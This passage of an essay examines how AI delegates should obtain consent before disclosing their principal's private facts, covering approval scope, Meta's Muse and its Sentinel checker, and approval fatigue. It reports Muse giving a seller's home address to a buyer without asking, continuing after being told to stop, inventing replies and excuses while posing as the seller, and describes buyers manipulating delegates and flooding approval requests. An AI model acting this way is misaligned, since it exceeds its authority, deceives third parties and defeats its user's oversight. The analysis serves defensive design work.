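Suppose *p* is the probability that Dana would allow a disclosure, *a* is what it costs her to answer a request, and *L* is what she loses if the delegate discloses something she would have withheld. Disclosing without asking is worthwhile only if

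(1 − *p*) × *L* < *a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*L*.

If an interruption costs Dana the equivalent of $1 and a wrongful disclosure costs $5, the delegate should disclose a fact without asking only if it is more than 80 percent sure she would allow it. If the fact is the lowest price she would accept, and a skilled buyer could use it to take $675 from her, the delegate needs to be more than 99.85 percent sure. Wu and colleagues' high-confidence predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time. At that rate, acting without asking makes sense only if a mistake costs less than about 18 times as much as an interruption.

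The formula assumes that Dana would answer correctly if asked, but people often answer wrongly. Suppose she would wrongly approve 40 percent of bad requests, the rate at which people approved overreach in Yan's experiment when they decided every action. Asking her would then prevent only 60 percent of the loss, but the threshold for her floor would still be about 99.75 percent.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a predictor meets such a standard for the facts that matter. If 98 of 100 requests concern mileage and tyres and two concern the floor, a delegate that discloses everything is 98 percent accurate and reveals the floor both times. About 69 percent of the answers Wu and colleagues used were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have been right about 69 percent of the time while protecting none of the items people wanted withheld. Their predictor without any history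 scored slightly lower, at 66.9 percent, but would have protected more than two-thirds of those items.

The predictor's accuracy also varied between people and between types of data. It averaged 69.7 percent for the fifth of users with the least accurate predictions and 97.6 percent for the fifth with the most accurate. For one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, it was 49 percent. Accuracy was 100 percent for hobbies but only 59.1 percent for payment details. Most errors on payment details were wrongful refusals, which are inconvenient but reveal nothing. The errors on employment details and travel history were more worrying, because the predictor would have shared 28.6 percent of the items that people wanted withheld.

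Because the two kinds of error differ, one compromise is to let the delegate refuse a disclosure based on a prediction alone but require Dana's approval to share. A mistaken refusal might lose her a buyer, but she could often find it in the log and reply in time. This would save less work, though. Roughly 64 percent of predictions were to share, going by Wu and colleagues' published rates, so Dana would still have to answer most requests. She could reduce the number by letting the delegate share facts whose disclosure would do little harm, such as the car's mileage.

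### Whether a prediction counts as consent

Even if the software correctly predicted that Dana would let Nadia have the address, Dana wouldn't have given permission. Consent is something a person does, and a prediction is only evidence that they would do it. Similarly, a neighbour who correctly guesses that Dana would lend him her bicycle still doesn't have her permission to take it.

A defender of prediction can reasonably argue that Dana consented when she switched the predictor on. If she told a friend to deal with buyers as she would, the friend could use his judgment, and an honest mistake wouldn't mean he had acted without her authority. But what Dana agreed to depends on what she understood. If she thought the software would only handle questions about mileage, she didn't agree to let it release her medical reason. She would also need some idea of how often it makes mistakes.

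General permission also can't override what a person has said about a particular case. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" allows one disclosure and reserves the decision about the next. A predictor that treated this answer as a reason not to ask would go against that instruction. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the firm answers, but a product that learned from every approval would have it.

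Another reply is that people can inspect a prediction and correct it. Wu and colleagues want users to be able to revoke permissions and give feedback, and *It's My Agent, Not Me* recommends letting people inspect and revise their limits as circumstances change. ARIEL makes inspection easier because it can show the earlier answer behind each decision. An explanation from a language model alone is less useful. When Flemings and colleagues had models reason in writing before deciding based on a person's past answers, the models' judgments got worse, and the reasoning contained false claims about what the person had preferred.

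A mistaken rule about a secret has to be corrected before the delegate discloses the secret. The delegate could show Dana each inferred rule before using it, for example "give private buyers the address once they have agreed on a price". If she accepts the rule, it has the same standing as one she wrote herself. Reading a rule takes less effort than writing one, but she could easily miss that this rule doesn't mention a viewing time. She would be more likely to notice if the delegate also showed her a request that the rule would allow, such as Nadia's.

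## What a person has agreed to when they approve

When Dana's delegate asks whether it may give Victor her address, it is asking about one buyer who wants to see one car. If she taps "allow", she has clearly agreed to that. She may not have agreed to let the delegate also give the address to Nadia, or send it to Victor again if he drops out and comes back in three weeks. Her tap doesn't show what she wants in these cases, so either the product's designers or the delegate will decide for her.

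### The scope of an approval

The scope of an approval is the set of disclosures it permits. It depends on which facts the delegate may disclose, to whom, for what purpose, until when and how many times. An approval can be written as *A* = (*F*, *R*, *P*, *T*, *n*), where *F*, *R* and *P* are the permitted facts, recipients and purposes, *T* is the time it ends and *n* is the number of uses. It covers the disclosure of fact *f* to recipient *r* for purpose *q* at time *t* only if

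*f* ∈ *F*, *r* ∈ *R*, *q* ∈ *P*, *t* ≤ *T* and *k* < *n*,

where *k* is the number of times the delegate has already used the approval. Dana's approval for Victor might cover her home address, for Victor, for viewing the car, until Saturday at ten, once.

An end date matters even if the approval is good for only one use. Suppose Victor cancels before the delegate has sent the address, then writes again on 20 June, when Dana may be at the clinic and her home empty. Without an end date, the unused approval would still be valid. The number of uses matters most when the approval doesn't name a recipient, because a second use could then give the address to another buyer, whereas sending it to Victor again would tell him nothing new.

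The purpose restrains the delegate but not Victor, who can do as he likes with the address once he has it. The purpose still helps determine whether an approval applies. If Victor loses interest in the car but asks for the address so he can post Dana a brochure, an approval for a viewing doesn't cover his request.

People rarely state all five limits. A standing approval, such as "allow always", also covers later cases and may leave every limit open except the kind of action. If 20 buyers write to Dana and her delegate holds five facts that matter to the sale, a standing approval for "replies" could be read as permitting 100 disclosures, one for each pair of fact and buyer, when she may have had one or two in mind. For disclosures, it is better to read unstated limits narrowly by default, because a broad reading can reveal a secret, while a narrow one means she gets another approval request.

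Existing products let users set some of these limits. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, a Muse user can restrict a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. These options limit the purpose and duration of a permission, but not which fact the agent may disclose. They limit the recipient only if a "transaction" means a sale to one particular buyer.

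### Holding a fact, speaking for someone and telling

A delegate may have permission to hold a fact, to speak for its principal, or to tell that fact to a particular recipient. These permissions are easy to confuse because a delegate needs the first two to use the third.

Permission to disclose a fact has to be separate from knowing it and from speaking to a buyer. Dana's delegate must know her $9,000 floor to bargain, and it speaks for her whenever it writes to Victor. If those two things together amounted to permission, the delegate could tell him the figure. The same would be true of every delegate that bargains, since each one must know a reservation price and talk to the person who would most like to learn it.

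Meta keeps similar permissions separate for purchases. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse must get the shopper's approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, warns that an agent allowed to answer messages by itself may assume that it can also give out private details or arrange face-to-face meetings for its user. Muse had apparently done both in the case he describes.

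### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, wanted to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 and let Muse handle the listing as an experiment. He told Sataua that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the fullest account, which comes from interviews the Guardian published on 28 September. On 24 September, the seller, Robb, entered his address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always".

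That Saturday a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still for sale. Muse immediately said yes, agreed on a price with him and gave him the address. A few hours later Usman came with his wife and daughter to collect the keyboard, and he sent a message from outside to say that they had arrived. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and didn't know that anyone was coming. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology saying that the seller had got "tied up". Robb didn't write to Usman himself until a day after that, so Muse must have made up the excuse too. Usman had believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

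Robb also complained that Muse had accepted low offers without consulting him and had not marked its messages as coming from an AI. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb learned of the visit afterwards from Muse, and told it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

David Singleton, who runs consumer engineering at Meta's AI division, replied publicly that he wanted to find out what had happened. He added that when Meta investigated similar reports, it consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Sood points out that this did not establish what had happened to Robb.

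Robb then spoke to Singleton and gave a more specific explanation. "Allow Always" had given Muse permission to answer all his future Marketplace messages using the information he had provided, including the address. He had chosen it thinking Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. He said Meta had promised to make the choice clearer.

When Robb questioned Muse, it told him that it had wrongly combined the pickup location and the approval for automatic replies into permission to give buyers the address, and added, "I never asked for consent." This is weak evidence of what happened inside the system, because a language model composes such explanations afterwards and can be wrong about its own conduct. But the admission is compatible with Singleton's general defence, because Muse could have asked correctly for permission to reply without ever asking for permission to tell Usman where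 Robb lived.

Robb also told the Guardian that he instructed Muse to stop giving out his address and then had friends test it. By his account, it sent the address to five of them. This is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about "Allow Always", because he had already told Muse not to share his address.

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), based on internal company posts, describes other early faults in Muse, in which users received chats that seemed to be meant for other people. No reasonable reading of anyone's settings permits that. Usman's visit is more instructive here because it could have happened with every part of the permission system working as designed.

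### What Sentinel checks

Muse, Meta's AI agent, doesn't have final control over what it sends. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack through the data it reads. Each user has a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, split into two isolated areas. Muse works in one, with the user's files and the tools it runs. The security software is in the other, which Muse can't access, and includes a process called Sentinel that Muse can't override.

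When Muse proposes an action that would reach the outside world, Sentinel compares it with the permissions the user has already given. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the action goes through if it matches a permission; otherwise, the user gets a notification asking for approval. Sentinel can also block an action outright.

This arrangement is sound in two respects. A separate process does the checking, so a buyer who manipulates Muse still has to get past Sentinel. The user also receives the approval request without relying on Muse to send it. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude sometimes skipped asking for approval.

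Even so, Robb's address could pass such a check. Sentinel would have treated his "Allow Always" as permission to send replies on Marketplace. When Muse then proposed a reply there, it would have matched that permission, and the message would have gone out without anyone asking Robb. This reconstruction, based on Meta's description of Sentinel and Robb's account of the setting, requires no malfunction or attack, since Usman asked only what any buyer would ask.

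The false "yep I'm here!" would pass for the same reason. A permission to reply doesn't require the replies to be true, and Sentinel has no obvious way to check where Robb is.

A permission that named facts and recipients would have stopped the first message containing the address. Sentinel would have found permission to reply to Usman but none to tell him where Robb lived, and would have asked Robb. He would have faced one extra request for each buyer who got as far as arranging a pickup, perhaps two or three for a single keyboard. The check would also be harder to build, because software has to recognise the address in a message before it can look for a matching permission. An address is among the easier facts to recognise, though a description such as "I'm in the building over the bakery" would be harder to detect.

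### Whether Robb had authorised it by implication

People who act for others don't ask for approval of every sentence, and the law doesn't expect them to. Lawyers are a useful comparison because they keep their clients' secrets and negotiate for them. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 1.6, a lawyer may reveal information about a client's case if the client gives informed consent, if the disclosure is "impliedly authorized" to carry out the work, or if one of a few exceptions applies, such as preventing someone's death.

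According to the official comment on the rule, a lawyer has implied authority to make disclosures appropriate to the task, such as admitting a fact that nobody could properly dispute, unless the client's instructions or special circumstances limit that authority. A client who asks a lawyer to settle a claim for a broken leg has impliedly agreed that the lawyer may tell the other side about the injury, but not about a divorce.

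There is a good case that Robb had impliedly authorised Muse to give out the address. He entered it himself as the pickup location, which is useful only if a buyer learns it. The delegate didn't take it from his email. He then asked Muse to deal with buyers and chose the broader of two options. Muse gave Usman the address after they had agreed on a price, which is when most private sellers would give it. If Robb had asked a friend to sell the keyboard and given them the same information, he could hardly complain that the friend had told the buyer where to come.

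But the friend would first have asked when Robb was going to be at home. Muse arranged the visit without finding out, so disclosing his address did not help the sale that was supposed to justify it. Muse had told a stranger where Robb lived, Usman made a wasted journey, and Robb lost the sale.

The other objection is that Robb expected Muse to come back to him before accepting an offer. An unspoken belief doesn't normally limit an agent's authority, which depends on what a reasonable agent would gather from the principal's words and conduct. But Robb's belief had some basis, because Meta had announced that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Someone who had read that could reasonably suppose that inviting a stranger to their home would also count as sensitive.

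The dispute is more about whether Muse could set a pickup time than whether it could share the address. If Robb had authorised Muse to set the time, permission to tell the buyer where to go would follow almost automatically, but otherwise there was no reason yet to tell anyone. Choosing "Allow Always" for replies is weak evidence that he had also agreed to let Muse decide when a stranger should come to his door, particularly since he could have answered that question in a few seconds. The better view is therefore that he had implicitly agreed to let buyers have the address once he had confirmed a pickup, and that Muse sent it too early.

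The same argument can't be made for the messages to his friends, because a client's instructions override implied authority and Robb says he had told Muse to stop. If his account is right, Muse had no authority to send the address, even though Sentinel may still have held a matching permission. A permission stored in software only records what someone authorised, and it can be out of date or too broad.

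Delegates should also have less implied authority than lawyers. A client relies on a lawyer's training and can complain to a regulator or sue if the lawyer discloses too much. Dana has no comparable protection against a careless delegate. Her delegate can reasonably infer permission to share a fact if the sale can't go ahead without it, she has said nothing against sharing it, and a mistake would do little harm. The car's service dates pass this test. Her medical reason for leaving fails because a buyer can buy the car without knowing it. The sale requires her address, but sharing it by mistake could do significant harm, so it needs an explicit rule or an approval request.

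### What an approval request has to show

Consent counts under Rule 1.6 only if it is informed, which under the Model Rules means that the lawyer has explained the material risks of the proposed course and the reasonably available alternatives. A user who clicks a button marked "Allow Always" isn't told about either from the button. An approval request should show the scope of the approval, because Dana can't agree to a limit she doesn't see.

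Here is what a request about Victor might show her.

| Part of the request | What Dana sees | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "You can see the car at 14 Mill Lane on Saturday at ten." | Approving a "reply about the viewing" without realising that it contains her address |
| Recipient | Victor, private buyer, identity not verified | Taking him for a buyer who has proved who he is |
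| Reason | He has agreed to pay $9,800 and needs to find the car | Giving out the address before there is anything to collect |
| Duration | This message only, and not after Saturday at ten | Letting later buyers have the address too |

An approval request most needs to show the exact text of the message. "Reply to Victor about the viewing" accurately summarizes both the message in the table and one that proposes a time but leaves out the address, so Dana would need to see the text to tell them apart. The request should also show the contents of attachments, since a line reading "service history (PDF)" doesn't show that the invoices inside carry her name and address. If the message is long, the request should also mark any information that would be new to the recipient.

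Besides "allow" and "refuse", Dana could have buttons for alternatives such as "send only the part of town" or "suggest a public place". Arntz recommends a public meeting place for anyone who lets an agent manage a listing. Either button would let Dana keep the sale going without giving the buyer her address.

A request for standing approval can't show the exact words of later messages, which don't exist yet, but it can list the facts, recipients and powers the approval covers. Robb's screen might have read, "Muse will answer anyone who asks about this keyboard, agree on prices and pickup times, and give out your home address, without asking you again." If he expected more approval requests, he would have learned from the last few words that there would be none. Arntz makes a similar point about recipients when he contrasts "anyone who messages me" with "people I approve".

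A seller who read that sentence might well want the agent to send replies automatically but not to share the address automatically. The product therefore has to offer these permissions separately. With an all-or-nothing choice, a clear description would have told Robb what he was accepting, but he would still have had to accept all of it or answer every message himself.

### Who should write the request

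A counterpart can influence an approval request written by the delegate, because the delegate has been reading the counterpart's messages. This is a risk of having the delegate write the request, even though it seems the obvious choice because it has the reason for sending the message.

Suppose Victor is only posing as a buyer to find out when Dana's home will be empty. He tells the delegate that his transport company has confirmed the collection and needs her moving date for its insurance form. The delegate believes him and asks Dana, "May I send the moving date to the transport company, which needs it for insurance?" Dana has been expecting a quote from a transport firm, so she agrees. Nobody attacked the approval screen, but because the delegate repeated Victor's false description, Dana approved a disclosure to a transport company when the real recipient was Victor.

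The delegates that Shim and colleagues tested often failed to recognize requests for information when the requests looked like ordinary shared work. A delegate that misunderstands a conversation in this way can't be relied on to describe it accurately to its principal.

Separate software should therefore fill in as much of the request as possible from records that the counterpart can't rewrite. It can copy the words from the outgoing message and take the recipient from the account that will receive it. It can get the result of an identity check, or confirmation that a deposit arrived, from the service that handled it. In the example, Dana would then see that her moving date was about to go to Victor's account, whatever the delegate called him. Sentinel is well placed to do this because Muse can't alter it and every outgoing action passes through it.

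The reason for the message is the one part of the request that the software cannot copy from a record, because only the delegate can explain why it thinks the message is necessary. The request can still show that explanation under a heading such as "what your agent believes", next to the facts that the software has confirmed. For example, "Your agent believes this is a transport company. The account belongs to Victor, whose identity is not verified" would give Dana a reason to stop.

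This doesn't help if the records are wrong. If someone has taken over a verified buyer's account, they will appear under that buyer's name, and even an honest request will mislead Dana.

### Tying the approval to the message

If the delegate can still edit a message between Dana's approval and sending, her approval covers words she has never seen. The delegate might add a friendly line such as "I'm away from Sunday, so Saturday is best", which tells Victor a fact she had withheld.

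Software can prevent this by binding the approval to the message. It first computes a fingerprint of everything Dana saw:

*h* = *H*(message, attachments, recipient, end time, serial number).

*H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string that in practice no other input will produce. The software stores the fingerprint *h* when Dana approves. Just before sending, it recomputes the fingerprint from what is about to go out, and sends the message only if the two match, the end time hasn't passed and the serial number is unused. Changing even one letter makes the match fail, and the serial number stops the delegate from using the same approval twice. The comparison has to run outside the delegate, in code that handles every outgoing message, or a misled delegate could skip it.

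A reply's meaning can still change after approval, even if its words stay the same. Suppose Victor asks whether he can come at ten, and Dana approves the reply "Yes, that's fine." Before it goes out, he writes again, "So you'd take $9,000?" The approved reply would now confirm her floor price. The software can prevent this by including Victor's latest message in the fingerprint, so that a new message from him cancels the approval.

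Under exact binding, Dana has to approve a message again even if the delegate only corrects a spelling mistake, and a buyer who sends five short messages in a row could cancel her approval five times. Letting the delegate make "minor" changes without new approval would require someone to judge which changes are minor. "Saturday at ten" and "Saturday from ten" differ by one word, but the second suggests that she will be at home all day. A better way to reduce repeat approvals is to put the sensitive part in a short message of its own. Dana could then approve one line containing the address, while the delegate handles the pleasantries under its ordinary permission to reply.

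### Taking an approval back

Withdrawing an approval affects only disclosures the delegate hasn't yet made. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen. Dana can't take back what a buyer has seen either, but can at least ask the delegate's maker to delete its copy.

She also has to withdraw the right permission. If she stops the delegate from telling buyers her address, it can still use the address to work out delivery costs. If she deletes the address from its memory, the delegate may find it again in her email. If she switches off automatic replies, it will stop answering anyone, including a buyer who is already on his way.

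Robb's test with his friends suggests another way for a withdrawal to fail. He gave his instruction to Muse. If it changed only what Muse tried to do, and "Allow Always" remained in force at Sentinel, then Sentinel would not have blocked a lapse by Muse. This is a guess about the cause, but any system in which one program talks to the user and another holds the permissions has to make sure that a user's "stop" reaches the second program.

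The delegate can safely carry that message only when it tightens a permission. Sentinel could therefore accept such instructions from Muse and require the user's own approval for any that loosen a permission. If a buyer tricked the delegate into passing on a false "stop", Dana would lose some time or perhaps the sale, whereas a false "allow" would give the buyer her address.

Withdrawing approval is sometimes simple. Microsoft's *Reset the data access settings for your agents in Copilot Chat* describes a button that cancels "Always allow" for an outside agent. Copilot then asks for confirmation with every prompt the user sends to that agent. A withdrawal should also cover old sessions, which kept their access in Claude Cowork, and approved messages that the delegate hasn't sent.

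Dana would also need a list of the people who already have the fact and what they expect to happen next. If she withdraws permission to share her address on Friday evening, Victor still plans to be at her door on Saturday at ten. In its launch statement, Meta promises a complete record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and such a record would be most useful in a case like this. The software could also run Robb's test for her by checking the last message that contained her address against the new permissions and showing her whether it would still be sent.

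## Approval fatigue

An approval request can show Dana the exact words of a message and the account that will receive it, but it protects her only if she reads it. Approval fatigue makes that less likely, because people take less care as requests multiply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness of approving an agent's actions one at a time.

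### Four reasons for a bad yes

Suppose Dana's delegate sends her its thirtieth approval request of the day, for a message telling a buyer that she has an appointment at her clinic on Friday, and she approves it. She may have stopped reading closely. She may also have misunderstood the request, perhaps because it named an attachment without showing its contents, or trusted the delegate to leave out anything private. Or she may have seen the clinic's name and approved the message anyway because she wanted to sell the car.

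| Cause | A sign of it | What should reduce the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | She catches bad requests early on and misses similar ones later | A break, or fewer requests |
| Not understanding the request | She reads it, but can't say afterwards what the message disclosed | A clearer request |
| Trust in the agent | She barely looks, even at the only request of the day | Seeing the agent make a mistake |
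| Wanting the task finished | She knows what the message disclosed, and approves more as the deadline nears | More time |

These causes are hard to separate because they often increase together. Thirty harmless requests in a row tire Dana and also give her a reason to trust the delegate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking a system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it had done well. Others blamed lack of time. A break should refresh a tired reviewer but leave that kind of trust intact. Seeing the system make a mistake should weaken the trust, but the reviewer would still be tired.

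An experiment could use these differences by putting the same bad request at a random point in each person's session, giving some people a break beforehand, showing others an error by the agent, and setting a deadline for a third group. Researchers would then ask everyone what they had approved, and could use eye-tracking and activity logs to check whether they had looked. Dissanayake and colleagues used both in a study of 36 people who checked code written by an agent. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed other faults while feeling highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had misread evidence of a fault. A person's account of how carefully they checked is therefore weak evidence about why they approved a request.

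Two other studies found bad decisions that fatigue doesn't easily explain. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 300 people wrote replies to personal messages and then compared them with an agent's replies. Harmful disclosures rose from 15.7 percent to 55.0 percent, because people often preferred the agent's more revealing reply or thought both were good. They were comparing drafts, not working through a queue of requests, so trust in the agent is the likelier cause.

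In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed the deception. Ninety-seven percent of participants trusted AI agents, and some were so absorbed in the task that they overlooked the danger. Li and colleagues suggest that people who delegate work focus on whether it is done and stop asking whether the result is safe.

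### Why more requests can catch less

A simple model shows how fatigue can make extra requests harmful. If *n* is the number of requests, *b* the share that are bad and *q*(*n*) the chance that Dana notices a bad one, then

bad disclosures caught = *n* × *b* × *q*(*n*),

where *q*(*n*) falls as *n* grows. The model assumes that she refuses whatever she notices.

Suppose Dana's delegate has 100 messages to send, and three contain something she would want to withhold. The delegate can ask her to approve all 100, or only the ten that look most sensitive, which include two of those three.

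| | Ask about ten | Ask about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages among the requests | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of noticing each | 80% | 30% |
| Bad messages caught | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Bad messages sent | 1.4 | 2.1 |

With ten requests, one bad message goes out without Dana seeing it, but she still catches more than she would if asked about all hundred. This advantage depends on how well the delegate chooses which messages to show her. Ten messages picked at random would contain 0.3 bad ones on average, and she would catch only 0.24. It also depends on how fast her attention falls as the number of requests grows. If she could still notice more than 53 percent of the bad messages while reviewing all hundred, she would catch more if asked about all of them.

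Sending people fewer approval requests doesn't guarantee that they will review them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who wrote rules received fewer requests than those who decided everything themselves, but approved a larger share of the bad ones, and the experiment couldn't establish why.

Turan (2026) simulated the same trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 commands that a coding agent might run. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous command falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64 percent of the commands for review and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when every command was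 reviewed.

Both rates are high because Turan chose difficult commands, and the software that sorted them was often wrong. The more important limit is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it. The simulation shows what would follow if attention fell in this way, but not how quickly a real person's attention falls, which a designer would need to know to set the number of requests.

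A counterpart can also cause approval fatigue deliberately. Dana's default sends her every question about herself that no rule covers, so a buyer could ask fifty trivial ones and then slip in one about Friday's appointment. Turan simulated such an attack. When the software asked for approval of 88 percent of routine actions, a harmful action sent after 50 harmless ones got through 40 percent of the time. When it asked for approval of 26 percent, the attack began to work only after roughly 100 harmless actions. Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, according to the Singapore Consensus. Dana's delegate could limit the damage by capping the number of approval requests that any one buyer can trigger in a day and declining to answer the rest of that buyer's questions.

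### Warnings before AI agents

People were clicking through security messages long before AI agents began sending them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier findings. Few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. People accepted consent notices with little thought when the notices looked like standard legal text. The effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

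Experience with browser warnings suggests that approval fatigue can be reduced. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* recounts that most people ignored the early warnings about insecure websites, and some experts wanted to abolish them. Designers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, after which people heeded them much more. But a browser maker can define an insecure connection once for everybody, whereas people differ on what an agent may disclose, such as whether a buyer may know about their clinic appointment.

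### What programmers approve

Most of the evidence about agents comes from programming, where an agent may need permission for dozens of commands in an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

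A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person approves those 97. To measure how carefully people review requests, someone has to plant one that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic studied approval fatigue in 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

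The drop from 17 to 5 percent fits approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the mistakes. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 180 would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 870 would still have approved it. Those people may not have understood the command or cared about code that wasn't theirs. They may also have already formed a habit of approving in earlier work, a kind of fatigue that a single session can't measure.

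Even the drop may have another explanation, because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. They may, for instance, have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that automatic review would replace most of these requests.

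Many programmers stop answering approval requests. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among users of OpenAI's Codex. A sizable minority had allowed every command that starts with "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

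In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports in which programming agents had damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with the user's review were among the causes in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval request hadn't shown what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

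The 80 cases aren't approval fatigue in the narrow sense of people reading requests carelessly, because there were no requests to read. Zhong and colleagues link them to fatigue by arguing that people switch the requests off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. That is plausible, but the reports can't show how often it happens, because people post about disasters and not about the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm.

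*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a Decoder article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The rise could come from growing trust or from fatigue, since both would look the same in Anthropic's logs.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

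The interviews show several causes of inattentive approval. One practitioner stopped caring because the requests were so similar, which reflects either fatigue or learned trust. Another had three hours to deliver some work, wanted to be finished, and didn't intend to read anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, which is another reason to be cautious about predicting permissions from earlier choices.

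The survey probably understates the problem. In answer to another question, 70.1 percent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, while 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The people and conditions differed, but the gap fits what Dissanayake and colleagues found about confidence.

### From commands to secrets

These approval rates all come from programming, and there are reasons to think Dana would do better. She can recognise her own address at a glance, while even a programmer can find a command hard to interpret. She would also get far fewer requests than someone who uses a programming agent all day. And people say they are stricter about private matters. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9 percent said the same of email and other personal information.

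Some reasons also suggest that Dana would do worse. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever runs it, but whether a message should include Dana's address depends on the buyer, so recognising the address isn't enough. The buyer can also steer the conversation to make a disclosure look routine. And the rise in harmful disclosures to 55.0 percent suggests that what people say about their privacy doesn't reliably predict what they approve. That result is the closest match to Dana's case because it comes from personal messages, but it compares people's own drafts with an agent's, rather than short runs of requests with long ones. The drop from 17 to 5 percent is therefore evidence that attention can fall, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how far Dana's would.

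### Asking only about the riskier cases

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while the agent worked. The paper rates this as strong protection that puts the heaviest burden on the user, and finds no method that offers strong protection with a light burden. It also notes a drawback in each common way of reducing the requests. For example, "Always allow" quietly widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 products let users narrow it again.

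The obvious remedy is to ask for approval only when the risk is high enough. The analysis cites RTBAS, a research system that screens actions by risk. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2 percent less useful. None of the 21 products had adopted such a method by April 2026.

The threshold for asking Dana for approval should account for fatigue. Each request takes a moment of her time and slightly lowers the chance that she will notice the next bad one. A question that seems worth asking by itself may not be worth asking when it is the fortieth of the day.

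Nobody reviews actions that fall below an approval threshold, and people disagree about which actions belong there. Turan had three simulated reviewers, language models with different attitudes to risk, sort the 125 commands. The pragmatic one classed 87 as safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ less or more, but a threshold that suits one person is likely to leave another exposed to risk or interrupt them with too many approval requests.

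Dana can avoid part of this problem by setting rules for routine questions, so that nothing has to score them. OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex. If too many ordinary actions need review, it suggests widening what the agent may do by itself instead of having a reviewer keep approving them. If every buyer asks whether Dana has smoked in the car, one "tell" rule ends those approval requests. Such a rule has little downside when the fact is harmless to everyone, but it would be a bad way to stop requests about her address.

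### Approving a plan, or a batch

Dana could also approve a plan for each buyer instead of approving each message. Under the plan for Victor, the delegate might name the part of town now, give the address once Victor has agreed on a price and a time, and mention only the last day for collection.

People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual requests. They may have more to object to in a plan, since it involves choices of method and taste as well as safety. The figure shows that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would spot a dangerous step.

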